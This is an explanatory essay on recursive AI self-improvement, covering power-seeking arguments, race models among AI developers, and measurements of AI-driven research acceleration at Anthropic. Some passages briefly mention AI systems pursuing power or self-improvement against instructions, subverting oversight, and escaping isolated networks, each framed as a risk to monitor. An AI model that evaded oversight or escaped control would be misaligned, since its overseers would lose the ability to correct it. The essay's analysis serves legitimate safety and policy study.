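A further objection comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He is writing about the pursuit of power, but the distinction also applies to self-improvement. An AI system might benefit from a redesign and still not attempt one against its instructions.

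In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis mathematically. The paper assumes an agent that always chooses the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome, and gives it random goals to represent our ignorance of them. Power is useful for most of these goals, but it is often impossible to tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is close to Bostrom's special case.

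Experiments on current models give some reason to doubt that they pursue stable goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided models' errors into bias, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its wrong answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model consistently pursuing the wrong goal would be expected to show bias. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but the results predict more incoherent failures as capable systems take on harder tasks that need longer chains of thought and action. A long, self-directed project of self-improvement would be such a task. Still, people make erratic mistakes while pursuing real goals, and AI systems might too.

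In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Peter Salib (2024) accepts that AI systems may have lasting goals but expects those goals to discourage self-improvement. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new system might dismantle the computers its creator runs on. Giving both systems the same goal may not help, because if each counts only the paper clips it makes itself, they will compete for materials. Salib predicts that if the choice were left to AI systems, progress would level off for a time around the human level, because they would be clever enough to see this danger but not to remove it.

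Bostrom's paper suggests a partial reply. Software agents can copy themselves and change bodies, so preserving a goal may matter more to them than preserving a particular program. A system that could reliably pass on its goal would then have little to fear from a successor. The disagreement is over whether AI systems would learn to align their successors before they learned to build them, and nobody has evidence about that. Salib also concedes that an arms race could force reluctant AI systems to improve themselves, although he expects them to cooperate more easily than people do.

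Today's loops do not depend on any such drive. Karpathy's agent, for example, spent two days improving a training program because he had told it to.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what rivalry does to the people who build AI. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities determine the result:

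- **Capability (c)** is a team's ability to build AI. Each team receives a random value between 0 and μ (mu).
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **The score (c − s)** decides who finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- **Enmity (e)** measures how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

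The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to one is worth es, so the team gains εes/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

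es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Because they all cut safety equally, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, the same as if all had been careful.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second-placed team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, an outcome it values at about s − Δ, while it values letting the leader win at (1 − e)s. It therefore does not overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so a leader that is only slightly ahead has to take large risks to stay ahead.

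The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rival teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If μ, the importance of skill, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

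Knowledge also tends to increase the danger, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, but making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

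These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. It also assumes that only the first AI matters and that every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work also improves the product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. The model describes how carefully teams build AI but includes no feedback from AI to research, so it cannot be used to determine whether a race would make self-improvement accelerate.

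### Rivals that can watch each other

A team's ability to respond makes a large difference. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 per cent at a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the firm continues. At a 3 per cent risk, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

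If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race must end by a definite point. A firm can stop there because it knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. Distrust has the same effect, since a firm that thinks its rival will never stop gains little by stopping first. At moderate levels of trust, learning sooner can even do harm for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

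This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models are about different kinds of information. In the model where information is dangerous, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and therefore how much risk they must take to win. In the other model, a team learns that a rival has stopped, so it knows that it can stop too.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that firms always race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. When the danger is moderate, either pattern can sustain itself.

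Firms that care only about their own profits will hold back only if racing is considerably dangerous. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, while slowing to the pace of safety research would raise them by 10 per cent. Restraint is then more profitable only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. Restraint is even harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build up a lead inside its laboratory before its rival can respond.

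Other writers disagree about whether danger can restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which coming second is so damaging that rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest. One side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race, so racing brings more danger and less advantage than its supporters expect. They often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

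### Promises to slow down together

AI companies' public statements are consistent with each being willing to stop only if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

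In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in the lead. Verification is difficult because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

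In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

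Meanwhile, the companies continued to automate their own research. Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). In the same month as Amodei's appeal, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined work (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026).

Also in September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warned that an explosion would leave governments little time to respond. Its writers include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Some of them therefore help to lead companies that are automating the research they warn about. The warning can still be sincere, since a company can want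 everyone to slow down and still see little point in doing so alone. But if a company promises to slow down only when its rivals do, it can carry on unchanged until then.

### Pressure in the growth equation

For a fully automated laboratory, the earlier growth equation was

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Rivalry mainly raises C, the stock of chips, because a company that fears falling behind spends more on them. It does not change λ or β, so the return to research, λ/β, stays the same.

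In the earlier loop with a growth exponent of 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. If λ is 0.75 and a frightened company doubles its chips, progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, and the doublings take 7, 10 and 14 months. Each still takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. To stop the doublings from getting longer, the company would have to keep buying more chips.

Cutting safety precautions can also speed up self-improvement. If a six-month round includes two months of safety tests, a company that drops them can complete three rounds a year instead of two. The saving is limited to two months per round, and the company may pass on flaws that the tests would have caught.

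Rivalry can also make each researcher less productive. Suppose two companies each have half of an industry's researchers and chips, and keep their results secret. They will duplicate many of each other's discoveries, just as researchers within a single laboratory duplicate some of each other's work, an effect represented by λ. At a λ of 0.75, each company progresses at 59 per cent of the pace of a merged laboratory. The loss is smaller if the rivals pursue different ideas and some results leak out.

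### Threats that slow the loop

Governments and companies also respond to threats by holding AI development back. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies need a licence for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each release were twice as efficient as the last, Moonshot's yearly gain would fall from fourfold to twofold.

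American export controls on chips slow China but not the United States. They could relieve the pressure on American laboratories by widening the laboratories' lead, but they also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

The danger can come from the AI itself. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Competition had not removed all restraint. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public did not wait long. Shelving a release also may not slow self-improvement, because the company can still use the model for its own research.

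*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy the data centres involved. If the threat were credible, a government would have a reason not to start an intelligence explosion, even if it expected to win the race.

A state can deter a rival's project only if it can detect it, and software that improves itself inside an ordinary data centre may show few outward signs. Deterrence could also encourage governments to hide their projects or finish them sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seems likely to gain a decisive lead, others could threaten or take pre-emptive action. They advise governments to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival, and to share information about incidents to reduce the risk of conflict.

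The same paper proposes more direct ways to steer automated AI research:

- Limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period.
- Require adequate safeguards, such as close monitoring of automated research, before a company may continue.
- Prepare ways to pause particular research work inside data centres.
- Run certain tests of automated researchers on isolated networks, so that the systems cannot escape or leak sensitive results.

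A limit on capability gains would directly limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. If efficiency could at most double each year, growth could be no faster than exponential, whatever the return to research. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse poorly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

Any such limit depends on knowing how much research AI already does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert oversight. It suggests that companies report some of these figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would help governments notice that research was speeding up, but a company could not learn from them whether a particular rival had slowed down, which it must know before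 it can safely slow down too.

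## What has been measured inside AI companies

A METR trial from February to June 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI coding tools. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The measured slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 could do far less than today's. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

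METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but its results became unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained least from AI, so the trial would underestimate the average benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. The time spent on a task is also hard to measure when a developer runs several agents at once.

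METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot directly tests whether a later model helps more than an earlier one, which a self-improvement loop depends on. It does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, making code run faster, which agents are especially good at.

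### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave the most detailed figures any AI company had released about its use of AI in research. The company's strongest model at the time was Mythos Preview, part of its Claude family.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
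| Code merged per engineer per day | Level in 2024 | 8 times that level, April to June 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Next research step judged better than a person's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

In the speed test, Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so it is not a speed-up of real training. When AlphaEvolve improved a routine that Google's engineers had already tuned, the gain was 23 per cent. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold across models is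 still informative, because every model started from the same code.

In a second experiment, agents worked on a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model was expected to score somewhere between the weak supervisor's own score and the score it would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a score of 70 would close half the gap. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

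The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents did much more than tuning, but they had a reliable score to aim at, which most research questions lack.

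The last row of the table concerns judgement, for which the Georgetown workshop had found no existing tests. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave each model the work up to that moment and had it propose a next step. A separate Claude with access to the outcome of the session then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

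Anthropic selected these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that does better on 64 per cent of known mistakes could be a valuable second opinion, but it would make research worse if it always overruled people. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is a better sign of progress than either figure alone, although with so few moments, chance could account for several points of it.

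In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

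Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold gain would literally mean. AI assistance would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

### From lines of code to research

An eightfold rise in code does not mean eight times as much research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people are tempted to write programs they don't need when code is easy to produce. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also reports that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so some of the work has moved from writing code to checking it.

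Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out in July 2026 how much research the extra code implies. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that their output depends on code and other work in equal measure:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Nobody knows the true value, but Kwa's results change surprisingly little with other values.

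| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In every row, researchers produce eight times as much code. If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on the other work. To produce eight times the code in a third of the former hours, they need AI to make coding 23 times as fast. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold rise in code, but would not at a much larger one.

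The eightfold rise in code also suggests that other work is not a strict bottleneck on research. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the code researchers wanted, because other work already filled half their time. This reasoning assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time.

Kwa's main doubts are about that assumption and the quality of the code. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task. Dividing by the central value, 1.83, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. The research speed-up would then be between 1.84 and 2.08, allowing for AI probably helping less with important code than with trivial code. Kwa suspects that longer code explains only part of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025,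 when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure still rose to 8 times in mid-2026.

Code that is barely useful is harder to adjust for. People at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies in a project, or to redo its whole statistical analysis for a single check, and they would not have written such code by hand. Anthropic's figures have the same problem. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. An engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the company did not save four years of an engineer's time.

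Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with him. His calculation assumes that AI did not speed up reading, planning or writing. If it did, the figure would be higher.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI development by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of progress is roughly proportional to

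labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under the formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast with the same compute. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. The fourfold gain reported in the staff poll would more than double the pace, but Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of producing a sustained doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or something other than labour was holding progress back more than the formula implies.

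### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the evidence so far concerns code, separate tests or people's impressions. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR study whether the models themselves were improving faster. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received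 access to the models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared the growth in scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the growth since then.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
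| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows only for error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

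METR offers several possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so that part of the increase was catching up.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. That judgement drew on more than the index, but outsiders cannot check the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

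The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders cannot use the assessment to calculate whether Anthropic's return to research is above 1, because growth in algorithmic efficiency is the numerator of that return. Anthropic has plausible commercial reasons for secrecy, but they apply most strongly to the figures that would settle the argument.

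Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and improving safety. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of the METR team during talks that METR disclosed. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised redactions.

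The assessment was still a check on Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

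In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is high.

### One jump or a steeper slope

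The doubled pace could mean that Anthropic now improves its models faster every month, or that one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, raised the average. If capability had been rising by 15 points a year, a single jump of 14 points would bring the next year's gain to 29 points, and so would a lasting increase to 29 points a year. After two years, the total gain would be 44 points with the single jump and 58 with the lasting increase. One year of data can hardly distinguish the two unless it includes enough models from after the jump.

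*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview release, gives reasons why the jump might be temporary or smaller than it appears. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump came from using more compute than the company's usual trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have optimised its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than those measured by outside testers.

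METR's data weaken the case for a single jump at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone could fit a step at that model, with the same slope before and after it. But the scores of newer unreleased models keep rising at the faster rate, which does not fit a single step. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was only a bigger model.

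dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope about 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data closely. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them. Each pair may be versions of the same model, in which case the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

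Even a lasting change of slope need not come from self-improvement. In a post about the METR results in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models showed a similar change in 2024. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so on this account Anthropic may have received the same benefit a year later.

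This is a serious alternative, and METR partly agrees with it, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's future pace could help show which explanation is right. After its change of slope, OpenAI's progress continued at the new pace without speeding up further. If a new training method caused Anthropic's change too, Anthropic's pace should also level off at about twice the old rate, whereas if feedback from AI-assisted research caused it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

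### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

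If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure for their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This speed-up was much larger than many specialists had expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Tadepalli, whose estimates of the return to research were just above 1, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times the compute, progress becomes four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, with AI contributing a factor of 2.1 and the extra compute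 a factor of 1.9. Measured logarithmically, AI's share is 55 per cent. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent leaves 44 per cent for AI, which alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast.

METR's finding about compute does not rebut this objection, because the finding concerns training runs and Tadepalli is writing about experiments. But the objection holds only if Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with its researchers' productivity. If extra compute became more expensive as Anthropic used more of it, the company would have added less, and AI would deserve a larger share of the credit.

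Anthropic bought the extra computing to make use of AI's help, so AI can fairly be said to have caused that increase over the past year. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when the supply of chips stops growing. Under that condition, Anthropic could not have bought the extra computing, which accounted for 45 per cent of the speed-up.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the view that the loop will soon stall, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. But the finding applies to a company that can keep buying chips, and does not show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

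### How productive the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the productivity of Anthropic's researchers by working backwards from the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the pace, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
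2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. After several months, the figure might be about 10.

Cotra's figure is far above Kwa's 2.5, although Kwa's is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn. It is close to the result of informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence, so the polls add little support for Cotra's figure.

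The second step also depends on the dispute over computing. If Anthropic increased its computing for experiments along with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, algorithms could improve three times as fast with three times the labour rather than nine times. Researchers would need far less help from AI to produce the same acceleration. METR could distinguish the two cases if it knew how much research computing had grown, and Anthropic could publish that figure without revealing any algorithm.

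### When the tests run out

These measurements cover tasks for which someone can say in advance what counts as success. METR reports that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic's index cannot show how close AI is to making such contributions, because most of the benchmarks behind it do not involve choosing a research direction.

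The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. METR noted that Anthropic's models were increasingly reaching the top scores, after which the benchmarks can't measure further progress. METR's own tests have the same problem. When it tested how long a task Mythos Preview could complete, the result was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Longer tasks would help, but people have to attempt each one first to establish its difficulty, and a task that takes a month is expensive to repeat.

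Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has released its own first set of these figures and plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. The computing figures would address the dispute between METR and Tadepalli if they separated experiments from training runs and recorded how both had grown. Similar figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

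## Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

While Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled, the company was hiring people and buying chips. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without those additions. The doubling alone does not show that Anthropic has such a loop, because a weaker loop can also double the pace as long as the company keeps adding people and chips.

Suppose extra staff and chips make a laboratory's AI 10 per cent more efficient. The better AI speeds up research, which brings another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total approaches 20 per cent, twice what the staff and chips would have achieved without feedback. If the laboratory keeps adding both at a steady rate, its progress settles at about twice the pace it would have without feedback. When it stops adding them, progress slows. But if each gain led to a larger one, such as 10 per cent,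 then 11, then 12.1, the loop would sustain itself without more staff or chips.

### A condition with three parts

Cunningham and colleagues work out how much of each gain comes back. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity from a 1 per cent rise in another. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, which was 0.5 in the example where a 10 per cent rise led to a further rise of 5 per cent.

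Their September 2026 calibration sets the return to research at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across past models, doubling the training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

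Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the response of research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling efficiency raises the AI's score by 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling requires twice the research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. (The exact slope is 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, and 1 ÷ 6.5 is 0.154.) Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

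The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. The loop would have needed a nearly 12-fold gain to reach the threshold.

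A loop of strength 0.56 could eventually make progress a little over twice as fast as outside inputs alone would. METR's later finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with either a loop that cannot sustain itself or a stronger loop at an early stage.

### How uncertain the inputs are

The estimate of 9 per cent is generous in one way, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and covers only human labour. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, which lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent per point.

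The estimate may also be too low because it is an average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

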